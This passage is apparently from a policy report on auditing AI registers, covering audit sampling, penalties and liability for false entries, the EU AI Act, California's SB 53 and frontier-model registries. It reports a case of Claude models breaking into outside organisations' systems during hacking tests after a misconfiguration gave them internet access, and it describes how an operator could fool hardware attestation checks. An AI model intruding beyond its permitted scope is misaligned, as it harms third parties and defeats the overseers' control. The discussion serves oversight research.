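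Under the rules on documents and inspections, the authority generally does not need to suspect anything first, so it could probably include a random sample of entries in its annual programme. But nothing obliges it to, and two provisions discourage it. The 2019 regulation requires authorities to choose their checks by risk, and Article 78 of the AI Act limits them to data that is strictly necessary to assess risks and exercise their powers. A provider selected at random might object that there was no reason to examine its system. The authority could reply that it cannot identify the risky entries without knowing how often the harmless-looking ones are false. An explicit mandate for a small random audit would prevent this dispute.

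Providers that claim their system is exempt from the high-risk rules could also object to sharing training and test data, because the right to see that data covers only high-risk systems. An auditor could demand the written assessment behind the exemption, but might have to show that the system is high-risk before seeing the evidence that would prove it.

The Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose AI model inside them, which probably includes many popular assistants. The office can order companies to give it access to a system, explain how the system works, and keep documents the office may need. It can also bring in outside auditors. A national authority that cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about a general-purpose model can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

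The restrictions are tightest for police and migration authorities that develop their own systems. Their technical documentation stays on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may read it. The public cannot see their entries in the EU database, so an official audit may be the only outside check on those entries. The supervisor therefore needs enough cleared staff to carry one out.

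### What an auditor needs to see

Suppose a council's entry states that its housing assistant can refund tenants and that an employee approves every refund. To test this, the auditor first has to read the model version, the council's instructions, the tools and the permissions from the live system. A demonstration or test copy could have an approval step that the live assistant lacks.

Even if the settings require approval, staff may have found a way around it. For example, one employee might approve 200 refunds at once without opening them. An auditor can discover this only from the logs. The auditor should choose which refunds to examine, because the council might pick its best cases, and should compare the logs with the council's bank records to check that no refunds are missing. The formula for sampling entries also applies to refunds. If 5% of refunds had no proper approval, examining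 59 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, as long as the log shows what the employee did.

The AI Act requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, so an auditor who visits once a year may find that half the year's logs have been deleted. A registrar could require longer storage for systems that handle money or benefits, but logs about tenants contain personal data, which is riskier to keep for longer.

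If the entry makes claims about performance, such as "answers 95% of questions correctly", the auditor needs to see the test results. The auditor also has to know which version was tested, who wrote the questions and whether the council or the supplier left out any other tests. Repeating a small part of the test is a good way to check the result. If the supplier has since replaced the model, the old result may be accurate but of little use for judging the assistant that tenants now use.

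The contract shows who can change the assistant and whether the supplier has to announce a new version. In 2022, the Dutch migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data had both outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing with the suppliers on who was responsible for what. The contract also limits the audit, because a council that has no right to see the supplier's tests cannot give an auditor that right. A government could prevent this problem in its own AI register by including a right of audit in every new contract, which would be much easier than negotiating for access after an accident.

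### Systems that never registered

An audit that samples register entries cannot select a system that was never registered, however many entries it checks. In 2024, auditors could have checked the entries for all 22 Dutch central government AI systems in the Algorithm Register and found every one correct, without learning anything about the 411 systems that were not in it.

To find unregistered systems, auditors have to sample organisations instead of entries. They visit an organisation, list every AI system it has and compare their list with the register. Unlike a two-list estimate, this does not depend on an existing second list. It also catches systems that the organisation wrongly considers too harmless to register, because the auditors list every system before judging which ones should be registered.

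The Dutch figures suggest that auditing a sample of entries would be manageable for central government. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 88% of the 70 organisations it surveyed used no more than three AI systems, which leaves about eight larger users. A random sample of organisations could easily miss most of these larger users, so the auditors should visit all of them and a random selection of the rest.

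Suppose the auditors visit all eight large organisations and find 200 systems that should be registered, of which 120 are. They also visit 20 of the 62 smaller organisations and find 30 such systems, 12 of them registered. Each small organisation they visit represents 3.1 (62 ÷ 20), so the 62 together have an estimated 93 such systems, about 37 of them registered. Across both groups, about 157 of 293 systems are registered, or 54%. With only 20 visits, the estimate for the smaller organisations would be rough, and the totals would still exclude any systems that staff hid from the auditors.

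Auditing private companies the same way would waste effort, since most have no high-risk system to find. Auditors could concentrate on recruitment agencies, lenders, insurers and other businesses whose ordinary work falls under Annex III. They would still need to select companies at random within each industry, because companies with something to hide are unlikely to volunteer for an audit.

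## Penalties and liability for false or missing entries

An audit deters false entries only if the declarant loses something when the auditor finds one. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A person tempted to break the law compares the gain with the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. On this account, a false entry pays unless:

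chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the false entry

Suppose a company would save €200,000 by falsely registering its applicant-ranking tool as exempt from the EU's high-risk rules. The authority audits 2% of entries, and its auditors recognise 70% of the false entries they examine. The chance of a penalty is 1.4% (0.02 × 0.7), so the fine has to exceed about €14.3 million (€200,000 ÷ 0.014) to make the false entry unprofitable on average. If the authority audits 10% of entries and its auditors recognise 90% of the false ones, the chance rises to 9%, and the fine has to exceed only about €2.2 million.

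These figures assume one gain and one round of audits. If the company saves the €200,000 only once but its false entry stays in the register through five annual rounds, the weaker audits have a 6.8% chance of catching it, and the necessary fine drops to about €2.9 million. If it saves €200,000 every year, it has a reason to keep lying each year unless the fine exceeds €14.3 million.

Halving audits and doubling fines would probably weaken deterrence, even though the expected penalty under this formula would stay the same and the authority would save money. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much better evidence that a higher chance of getting caught deters crime than that longer prison sentences do. Companies differ from individual offenders, but a manager who expects to change jobs in two years may well ignore a 1.4% chance of a fine,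 however large.

### Lower penalties for declarants who own up

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that an authority can offer a lower penalty for self-reporting without weakening deterrence. In the example, a company that has filed a false entry and says nothing faces an average cost of €200,000 (1.4% of €14.3 million). If the authority charges €199,000 to those who confess, confessing saves the company €1,000 on average. A company still deciding whether to lie faces almost the same cost as before. The authority saves the expense of investigating those who come forward, and the registrar gets a corrected entry.

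A company that confesses to a false entry should pay a lower penalty, but only if it confesses before it learns that auditors have selected it. If confessing were free at any time, a company could lie, keep the savings and confess when the audit letter arrived.

Under the AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, an authority setting a fine must consider whether the company reported the breach itself and how well it cooperated. But the Act doesn't specify a reduction for either, so a lawyer cannot tell a client how much self-reporting would lower the fine.

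### Where larger fines fail

Raising a fine beyond what a declarant can pay does not deter it further. A company with €50,000 in the bank can lose only €50,000, so a 9% chance of any larger fine costs it €4,500 on average, far less than the €200,000 it gains from the violation. Its directors may also close the company and continue the same business through a new one. An authority can respond by making directors personally liable, requiring insurance or a deposit, or keeping the company's product off the market.

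Large fines also fall on honest declarants, because auditors make mistakes. Suppose auditors check 2% of entries, wrongly judge 1% of the true ones they check to be false, and impose a fine of €14.3 million each time. Each honest entry would then cost an average of about €2,900 in fines, and a small company would face a slight risk of ruin. It might reasonably withdraw a useful tool to avoid that risk. Mistakes are most likely where the rules are vague, as with the AI Act's test of whether a system "materially influences" a decision.

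A register could let declarants correct a first error without a fine and reserve large fines for those who knew their entry was false. UK company law now makes a similar distinction. A person who files false information without a reasonable excuse commits an offence, and one who does so knowingly commits a more serious offence that can lead to two years in prison.

Penalties can also make entries less informative. Heavy penalties for omissions will lead cautious declarants to register even trivial tools such as spreadsheets and to write overlong answers, making it hard for inspectors to find the systems that matter. If only false statements are penalized, the safest entry contains as little as possible. A reader of *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* raised this second problem, arguing that the law's ban on misleading statements gives AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic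 risk.

A registrar can limit both padding and omissions by asking short, specific questions and penalising blank answers as well as false ones. For example, it could ask, "Can the system make payments without approval? If so, up to what amount?"

### Fines and prosecutions in the UK

The UK's best-known prosecution for false company information was of Kevin Brewer, a businessman who wanted to expose the problem. In 2013 he formed a company that named Vince Cable, then the business secretary, as a director without Cable's knowledge, and wrote to Cable to show how easy it was. In 2016 he formed another company in the names of other politicians. In 2018 a court ordered him to pay more than £12,000 in fines and costs, in what the government presented as the first prosecution of its kind. The case was easy to prove because Brewer had announced what he had done, whereas an owner who hides behind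 a nominee tries to conceal it.

Recent prosecutions have mostly concerned missing paperwork. The Insolvency Service, which investigates company misconduct, secured its first convictions over identity verification on 16 September 2026. Its *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports that three directors of two companies received fines of £80, £166 and £307, and that each also had to pay £85 in costs and a surcharge. All three were also convicted over a late annual filing.

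Two of the three had acted as directors without verifying their identity, although the online check is free. One of them completed it about nine months after the deadline, shortly before the court hearing. The largest fine went to a director who had verified his own identity but had not stopped an unverified colleague from acting as a director. Holding directors liable for each other's breaches could work well, because a colleague often learns of a breach long before an inspector does. But fines this small deter only people who would gain almost nothing by breaking the rule.

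Other penalties are similarly small. Spotlight on Corruption reports that Companies House can fine people no more than £2,000 for failing to verify, even in the worst cases. Prosecution is more likely in serious cases. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Essential Corporate News* (2025) says Companies House is likely to consider a case serious if a person or company has committed three or more offences in five years.

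Disqualification, which bars someone from running companies, probably worries a working director more than a fine. According to MLex's *Hundreds of directors prosecuted over filing issues, says UK's Companies House* (2026), courts disqualified 23 directors for serious failures to file in the first half of 2026. Their fines totalled £17,800, an average of less than £800 each. A ban would matter much less to a nominee who is paid to lend their name, since the real owner can hire another.

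The Register of Overseas Entities has much larger penalties. Companies House's *Third progress report* (2026) gives these totals to the end of March 2026:

| | Failing to register | Failing to update an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Warning notices | 5,290 | 3,670 |
| Penalty notices | 445 | 111 |
| Total value | £23 million | £555,000 |
| Average penalty | about £52,000 | £5,000 |
| Reversed, waived or written off | 144 | 16 |

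The total of 144 in the first column combines penalties that Companies House reversed, waived or wrote off, so it does not show how often Companies House was wrong. Companies House reverses a penalty that it should not have issued, for instance because the law did not apply to the company. It waives a penalty after a successful appeal. It writes off a correct penalty if, for example, the company has since registered or dissolved.

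Advani and colleagues estimate that between 3,400 and 4,900 overseas landowners had failed to register by early 2023. If the other 301 penalties all went to these companies, each had a 6% to 9% chance of receiving one that stood. At £52,000 per penalty, the expected penalty was between about £3,200 and £4,600, a modest price for keeping the ownership of a London house secret. This may be an overestimate, because the £23 million is the value of the notices, not the money collected. Companies House describes unpaid penalties as a priority and can ask a court to secure the debt against the property.

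The warnings may have achieved more than the penalties, since some companies presumably registered after being warned. However, writing off penalties for companies that register late weakens the incentive to register on time, because an owner can wait for the penalty notice, then register and hope to pay nothing. Kaplow and Shavell's discount, by contrast, is for people who come forward before anyone catches them.

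A pilot scheme for ordinary UK companies suggests that warnings have little effect on persistent offenders. Between February and November 2025, Companies House warned 1,354 companies, chosen because they had repeatedly failed to file, and 66% later received a penalty. Companies House has not yet established whether the penalties made them comply.

### Sanctions that need no fine

An overseas company that owns land in the UK but has not registered cannot easily sell it, lease it or borrow against it. This penalty grows with the value of the property, and nobody has to calculate what the owner gained by hiding. It is almost certain to apply when the owner tries to sell, because the buyer needs the Land Registry to record the sale. The penalty matters much less to a family that plans to keep the house for forty years.

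The restriction seems to have improved coverage but not accuracy. In Tax Policy Associates' figures, almost no recent buyers were unregistered, but the share claiming to have no beneficial owner had roughly doubled. A company can sell its land once it has registered, whether or not its entry is true. An owner who wants both secrecy and a sale therefore has a reason to file a false entry instead of none.

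Companies House can also strike a company off, which removes it from the register and dissolves it. In the year to March 2026, it began a fast version of this process against 920 companies it believed had been registered on a false basis. The High Court has also shut down five companies that filed false accounts, some of them forged, claiming turnovers of up to £642 million, although none had any genuine business. Dissolution is a serious loss for a company with property or customers, but a fraudster can replace an empty shell company cheaply within days.

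Pi and colleagues explain that in China, a company that does not file or meet the requirements can lose the right to launch its service. This penalty deters even a company that could easily afford a fine, because the company loses users and revenue every week the launch is delayed. It is less useful against a company that files a plausible but false description, unless the regulator discovers the falsehood and withdraws its acceptance.

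The AI Act also contains restrictions of this kind:

- A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database, and must tell the provider or distributor.
- Police may use live facial recognition in public places only after registering the system, except in urgent cases, when they must register it without undue delay.
- If any provider has failed to register a high-risk system, the authority first orders it to do so. If it still does not, the authority must restrict or ban the system, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

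The first rule could be the most effective, because every public buyer would check the database at no cost to the authority. A company that stayed out of it would lose hospitals and benefits offices as customers. However, the rule does not cover private buyers, and it does not help a buyer whose supplier denies that the system is high-risk.

Banning a system can also hurt the people who depend on it. If a hospital's triage tool has an outdated entry, switching the tool off overnight could do more damage than the entry did. It would be better to set a short deadline for correcting the entry, and to suspend only systems whose entries hide a danger.

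### Slovakia's reversed burden of proof

An authority that wants to punish a false entry normally has to prove that it is false. Slovakia's law on its register of public-sector partners, Act 315 of 2016, puts this burden on the company instead. Anyone can ask the court to examine an entry if they give facts that raise a reasonable doubt about it. The company then has to prove that it named the right owner. If it cannot, the court removes it from the register, and it can lose its public contracts.

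The court can also fine the company the amount it gained, or between €10,000 and €1 million if it cannot establish the gain. By Becker's reasoning, a fine equal to the gain deters lying only if the authorities catch every liar. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to be more than ten times the gain. The loss of contracts, and the separate fine for the lawyer or other professional who made the entry, may provide some of the missing deterrence.

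Reversing the burden of proof raises the chance of a penalty, because doubtful cases no longer go in the declarant's favour. Suppose that when auditors examine false AI register entries, they can prove 40% false, are misled by 30%, and cannot settle the other 30% because the records are missing. The authority can then penalise 40% of these entries if it has to prove its case, but 70% if the declarant has to prove the entry correct. If auditors examine 10% of entries and the declarant gains €200,000 from a false one, the fine needed to deter a false entry falls from €5 million to about €2.9 million.

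The argument for this rule is stronger for AI than for company ownership in one respect. An operator usually has the settings, logs and test results that would prove its entry true, whereas a company may honestly struggle to find out who ultimately owns or controls a foreign shareholder. An operator that cannot show that staff review its decisions has probably not kept the records it should.

Reversing the burden of proof also punishes people who make true entries but keep poor records. The Dutch police could not always demonstrate that iTrechter, their old system for searching data, followed normal security principles. If they had called it secure in a register, they could have been punished under a reversed burden even if the entry was true. Some claims are also difficult for anyone to prove, such as that a system never profiles people. A fair version of the rule would apply only to specific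 statements that the operator could document, and only after a challenger had given a reason for doubt. It would also suit corrections and civil fines better than criminal cases, where the accused has a right to be presumed innocent.

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to demonstrate, on a reasoned request from an authority, that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. This duty does not cover every statement in the provider's database entry.

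### What the AI Act punishes

The Act sets maximum fines and leaves most of the details to member states:

| Conduct | Maximum fine for a large company |
|---|---|
| Not registering a high-risk system | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Giving an authority false, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
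| Making a false entry that no authority has asked about | Not stated separately |

The last row is a gap, because a provider usually fills in the database on its own initiative, not in reply to a request. An authority could argue that a provider that registers false information has not properly registered, so the higher maximum applies. The provider could answer that it did register and that the Act punishes false information only in replies. Until a court decides, an authority can avoid the problem by writing to the provider and asking it to confirm the entry, since a false confirmation is clearly a reply to a request.

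For smaller companies, the maximum fine is whichever of the two amounts is lower. A provider with a turnover of €10 million can be fined at most €300,000 for failing to register. If it gains €200,000 by not registering, an authority would have to catch it more than two thirds of the time to deter it with fines alone. The maximum for a false reply is €100,000, so the same gain would exceed the fine even if the authority caught the provider every time. The lower limits protect start-ups from ruin, but they mean the authority must rely on its power to take products off the market.

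Another gap is that the €15 million maximum fine applies to breaches of the duty to register high-risk systems, but not of the duty to register systems that the provider considers exempt from the high-risk rules. Member states can still set their own penalties for this, since they have to provide for any breach of the Act, but those penalties may differ from country to country.

The AI Office, which supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, has wider powers. It can fine a provider up to the €15 million or 3% maximum for breaking any provision that applies to it, including those not on the list. It can also charge up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day the company ignores certain orders. A daily charge deters delay better than a single fine because the total grows each day.

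These penalties will have little effect soon. The fine for not registering a high-risk system depends on Article 16, which does not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. If the duty to register has applied since August 2026, as Henning argued, it will have existed for 16 months before its main penalty applies. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An official who finds in 2029 that an old hiring tool for private employers has no entry may therefore have no violation to punish.

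### False statements by frontier developers

California and New York have laws against false statements, though they cover documents that developers publish or send to the state, not entries in a public register. In California, SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, bars a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own safety framework. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

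Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the penalty at up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty also applies to a large developer that does not publish a required document, does not report an incident, or breaks its own framework. This partly answers the objection that the law encourages developers to disclose less, since a large developer must still publish the required documents, although it can say less in interviews and blog posts.

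The penalty section covers only large developers, broadly those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no penalty under that section. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a competitor or a member of the public who spots a false statement has to persuade that office to act.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. The exception is reasonable, because the science of catastrophic risk is uncertain and honest experts disagree. The cut is harder to defend, because $1 million is only 0.2% of a year's sales for a company with revenue of $500 million. Even if the state caught every false statement, the fine alone would deter only those worth less than $1 million to the company.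 With a 10% chance of a penalty, that threshold falls to $100,000. A court could raise the total by counting each misleading statement as a separate violation, and damage to the company's reputation could cost more than the fine.

In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into incidents involving its models, including one at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). In November he sued the company, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)).

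These are allegations, and the case may not reveal much about SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack, which the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called a mistake. Misleading the public can also break older consumer protection laws, which let a state sue without an AI register or AI statute.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar model. The state's attorney general can sue large developers that make false statements or fail to submit required reports, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet been enforced. The higher penalty for repeat violations makes sense where intent is hard to prove, because a company that repeats a violation can less plausibly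 call it a mistake. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares with the other two.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. The FRONTIER Act, in its July 2026 version, would require large developers to register with a federal official. An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would bar developers from deploying advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The penalty would be at least $1 million for each day of violation, or at least $365 million over a year, which is enough to worry companies that could ignore California's maximum. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first, though members could reintroduce them in the next Congress.

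### Liability for harm

A penalty for a false entry punishes a declarant for misleading the registrar or the public, whereas liability for harm requires someone to compensate the people a system has injured. Suppose a council registers a housing assistant and states that an employee approves every refund to tenants. If nobody approves them, the council deserves a penalty for the false entry, even if every refund is correct and no tenant loses money. If the council instead states that the assistant pays refunds without approval, and the assistant sends one tenant's £2,000 to a stranger, the council owes the tenant compensation even though its entry is true.

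A law that provides for only penalties or only liability leaves a gap. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 lost its liability provisions before it was adopted. A developer can therefore owe California $1 million for a misleading statement about risk, while people harmed by its model have to rely on other law. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would instead let people sue over harm from AI systems much as they can over defective products.

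The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, already provides for compensation when defective products, including software and AI, cause damage. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes the defect, which is similar to Slovakia's rule for company owners. The directive covers harm such as injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would not help a job applicant whom a ranking tool unfairly rejected.

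Shavell argued in 1984 that liability deters poorly when injurers cannot pay for the harm they cause or when victims are unlikely to sue. Many people harmed by AI would have trouble suing because they do not know that software was involved or who ran it. An accurate register could help them find out, which is a reason to punish missing entries even when nobody can yet show harm.

The two kinds of liability can also work against each other. If an operator admits in its entry that a fraud-detection tool wrongly flags 8% of honest claimants, the claimants' lawyers will quote the figure in court. This gives the operator a reason to leave it out, just as New York employers had a reason to withhold bad audits of their hiring tools. Legislators could protect candid entries by barring their use in court, but that would deprive victims of evidence. Requiring the error rate in every entry seems better,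 because an operator that omitted or falsified it would then face a penalty. The law should also state that an accurate entry is no defence, or operators could treat registration as permission to cause the harm they had disclosed.

### When the declarant is a public body

Most existing AI registers outside China cover the government's own systems, where fines make the least sense. If a council pays a fine to the national treasury, taxpayers' money moves from one public body to another. Residents may lose services as a result, while the officials who filed the false entry pay nothing themselves.

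The AI Act lets each member state decide to what extent its public bodies can be fined. For the EU's own institutions, it caps fines at €750,000 for most breaches, including breaches of registration duties. The fines go into the EU budget, which also funds the institutions. The department at fault still loses money, and its managers have to explain the loss. But the fine is unlikely to exceed what a department could save by skipping an impact assessment on a large project.

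In 2024 the UK Information Commissioner fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 under data protection law for accidentally publishing details of its entire workforce. The fine would have been £5.6 million, but the regulator has a policy of reducing fines for public bodies to avoid taking money from public services. The policy is humane, but it lowers the expected penalty for police forces and hospitals, which run some of the most sensitive systems.

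The UK's AI register has no penalties, as Pi and colleagues note, although the House of Lords committee called for some in 2022. A fine would probably be the wrong remedy. The finance ministry could instead refuse to fund a system until its department had registered it, which would work like the restriction on overseas landowners. It could also require a minister to explain a false entry to Parliament.

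Personal penalties would have more force. Each British department already has a senior official who is responsible for its entries, and a false statement could count against that official as false accounts would. But officials might refuse to sign anything they had not checked themselves, or might blame a junior colleague. Limiting the penalty to officials who knew an entry was false, or who ignored a warning, would reduce both risks.

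Suppliers should sometimes pay when an entry is wrong. If a company replaces the model inside a council's assistant without telling the council, the entry becomes outdated through no fault of the council's staff. The council could require suppliers to announce such changes and to cover the cost if they do not. A small council has little power to impose these terms on a large technology company, so the government would do better to include them in a standard contract for all public buyers.

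## What oversight of a risky deployment would need from a register

Most of the evidence about false register entries comes from company ownership registers. How much of it applies to AI registers depends on how similar the entries are, and they differ in how fast they go out of date, how many there are, and why a declarant might get one wrong.

### Where the comparison with company ownership breaks down

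A company's owner may stay the same for decades. If a company changes hands once every ten years and updates its register entry only at a yearly confirmation, the entry is wrong for an average of six months after each sale, or about 5% of the time. If a developer updates an AI agent every month but revises its entry only every six months, the entry describes an old version for at least five months in every six.

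Updating entries on a fixed date works tolerably well in company ownership registers, but an AI registrar should tie updates to events, such as a new model version, tool or use.

No document can establish what an AI system will do in the way that share certificates and contracts usually establish who owns a company, because the system's behavior depends on what people ask of it and which other software it can access.

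A regulator could examine every developer of frontier models because there are only a handful, whereas Companies House could never have examined 5.5 million companies closely. The regulator would have to sample deployments (systems in use by particular organisations), because one model may be part of thousands, each with its own tools and permissions. Even if it knew every developer well, it might be able to test only a few model versions in full. Six developers that each offered three models and updated them monthly would produce 216 versions a year.

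Identity checks matter less for AI registers than for company registers, because a ministry or a well-known AI developer cannot disappear and return under a new name as the owner of a shell company can. Known organisations have different motives to mislead, such as avoiding the duties that come with a high-risk system, but the lessons about audits and penalties still apply.

AI declarants can also make honest mistakes of a kind that is unlikely when people declare that they own a company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. If Anthropic had written "no internet access" in a register,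 the entry would have been honest but false. Testing the connection could have prevented that mistake, which a penalty for lying could not have done.

### Matching the checks to the use

The table sets out what a register would need for four uses.

| | Knowing who operates a system | Tracing an incident to it | Choosing whom to inspect | Relying on a stated safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | Operator, supplier, accountable official, status | Model version, instructions, tools and permissions, with the date of every change | Purpose, number of people affected, powers, any exemption claimed | What the safeguard does, when it applies, how often it fails |
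| Evidence | Company number, supply contract | Software fingerprints, change history, logs | Contracts, advertising, usage figures, complaints | Live settings, logs, repeated tests |
| Check | Automatic comparison for every entry | Automatic matching for every version, plus practice traces | Audits of random and high-risk entries | Full check by someone the declarant did not choose |
| Updating rule | Within ten working days, with yearly confirmation | At the moment of change, keeping old versions | When the use or the powers change | The check lapses when the model, tools or use change |
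| Damage if false | A letter goes to the wrong office | Inspectors suspend the wrong system or miss the cause | A dangerous system escapes inspection | People face a danger that the authority thought was under control |
| Response to a false entry | Correction, then a penalty | Penalty, and limits on the system until its records are reliable | Immediate inspection and more frequent audits | Suspension or tighter limits until a new check, with the heaviest penalty for a deliberate falsehood |

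A fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

The UK's AI register could support the first use almost as it stands, if departments confirmed their entries every year. Tracing an incident is harder because the investigator needs the register's history. If an accident happened on 3 March and the supplier replaced the model on 20 March, an entry that shows only the current version won't show which model was in use at the time of the accident.

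The investigator also needs to know which logs exist. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents. The fourth, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, was in another set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic had overlooked that set and noticed it only while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. A list of where each version ran and where each log was kept would have made the first search more reliable.

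Few governments could make much use of such a list yet, because they would first have to hear about the incident. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

An error in a register entry matters less when an authority is using the entry to choose whom to inspect, since the inspection may correct it. When an authority relies on a safeguard stated in the entry, no later step corrects the error. People remain exposed to the system because an official believed the entry, and they may be harmed before anyone notices it was wrong.

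### A register of frontier models

Most AI registers list uses of AI. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed national registers of the frontier models themselves. A developer would have to register a model before giving the public access to it, if the model met any of these conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- the training data contained at least 10¹⁴ tokens (words or parts of words);
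- the model uses at least 10¹² parameters, its adjustable numbers, at a time;
- training took at least 10²³ operations, and the model either learned mainly from data on a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons or hacking, or has shown that it makes such work easier.

These thresholds mostly measure size because tests of dangerous abilities were not good enough to replace them. McKernon and colleagues expected to revise the thresholds often, since developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing.

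The developer would describe the model's size, training data, hardware, security and test results, and how it monitors the model after release. It would not have to meet any safety standard, because McKernon and colleagues thought standards were too immature in 2024. They wanted the register to give governments the knowledge to write better ones.

To limit paperwork, a developer could group similar models into a family and give full details only for the most capable. A new version would need a full entry if it was, for example, 20% above the most capable earlier version in size, computing or data, or in a test of a dangerous ability. For smaller changes, the developer would report only the version's name. The developer would also have to confirm or correct its entries twice a year, because McKernon and colleagues considered quarterly updates too burdensome and yearly ones too slow.

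Read literally, the 20% rule would let a developer raise the computing by 19% every month without triggering a full entry. After six months, the computing would be 2.8 times what it was at the start (1.19⁶). The twice-yearly confirmation should reveal this, but only after the public had been using the larger versions for months. Measuring each increase from the last full entry would close this gap. A bigger problem is that a model can become more dangerous without growing, for instance when its developer gives it new tools.

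The proposal's main sanction falls on customers, who could use a qualifying model only if its developer had registered it. Developers would also face fines, either daily or as a share of turnover. The rule for customers resembles the UK's restriction on overseas landowners, which seems to have got companies to register without making their entries true. It would probably have the same effect on AI developers.

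McKernon and colleagues also suggest a logo to show that a model is registered. Customers could easily mistake it for a safety approval, although the developer would only have filed the forms.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) says it is unclear what a register that tracks models over time should store, or how anyone could verify it. A product such as ChatGPT contains several models, along with filters that screen requests and answers, and the developer changes these parts throughout the product's life. Under the 20% rule, a developer that weakened a filter would not have to submit a full entry.

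More recent proposals concentrate on speed. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that people cannot check such systems by hand, because a system may have changed by the time they finish. They want one program to inspect the system continuously and another to repair any breach it finds. The inspecting program would need information that is complete, current and attestable, meaning that someone can confirm it even if they do not trust its source. So far this is a research plan. Faster inspection would only produce wrong answers sooner if an operator gave the program false information.

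The World Internet Conference wants countries to coordinate their checks so they can compare developers' safety commitments and track them over time. This would spare a developer from proving the same fact in 20 countries, but it leaves open what counts as proof.

Pi and colleagues explain that China already has separate filings for services and for the large models they run on. Other countries could link these two kinds of entry. The developer would describe the model once, and each customer would cite the model's entry number and describe its own tools, permissions and use.

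### What chips and software can prove

A registrar could, in principle, confirm that the model in use is the registered one:

1. The developer gives the registrar a fingerprint of the model and of the program that runs it.
2. The operator loads both into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that protects its contents even from the chip's owner.
3. The chip calculates the fingerprint again and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
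4. The registrar compares the signed fingerprint with the registered one.

If the two match, the registrar can be fairly confident that this chip ran the registered software, without seeing the model or its users' data. But the method was not ready for wide use in 2024. Reuel and colleagues reported that existing hardware lacked the built-in software the method needs, that this software might have to be unusually secure, and that the checks could slow the largest systems too much. Marino and Lane still describe it as an open problem to confirm facts about a system without direct access to it.

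Even when the fingerprint matches, an operator could deceive the registrar by running the registered model on a sealed chip for the check and handling real cases on another machine. To prevent this, every real decision would need its own signature, so that an auditor could spot an unsigned one, such as a decision to stop a benefit payment. The fingerprint also covers only the files included in it. If it left out the permissions, a council could let its housing assistant make payments without changing the fingerprint.

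Other technical proofs have narrower uses. Reuel and colleagues describe a protocol for proving which data a developer used to train a model. The protocol can miss small additions of harmful data, such as those that plant a hidden trigger, and the developer has to show the verifier its data, model and code. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system can or cannot respond in a certain way. Researchers have used it on neural networks that help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, but many of its methods are too complex to use on the most advanced models.

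None of these methods can prove that a frontier model is safe. A matching fingerprint shows that the model is the one somebody tested, so its value for safety depends on the test.

### Models that suspect they are being tested

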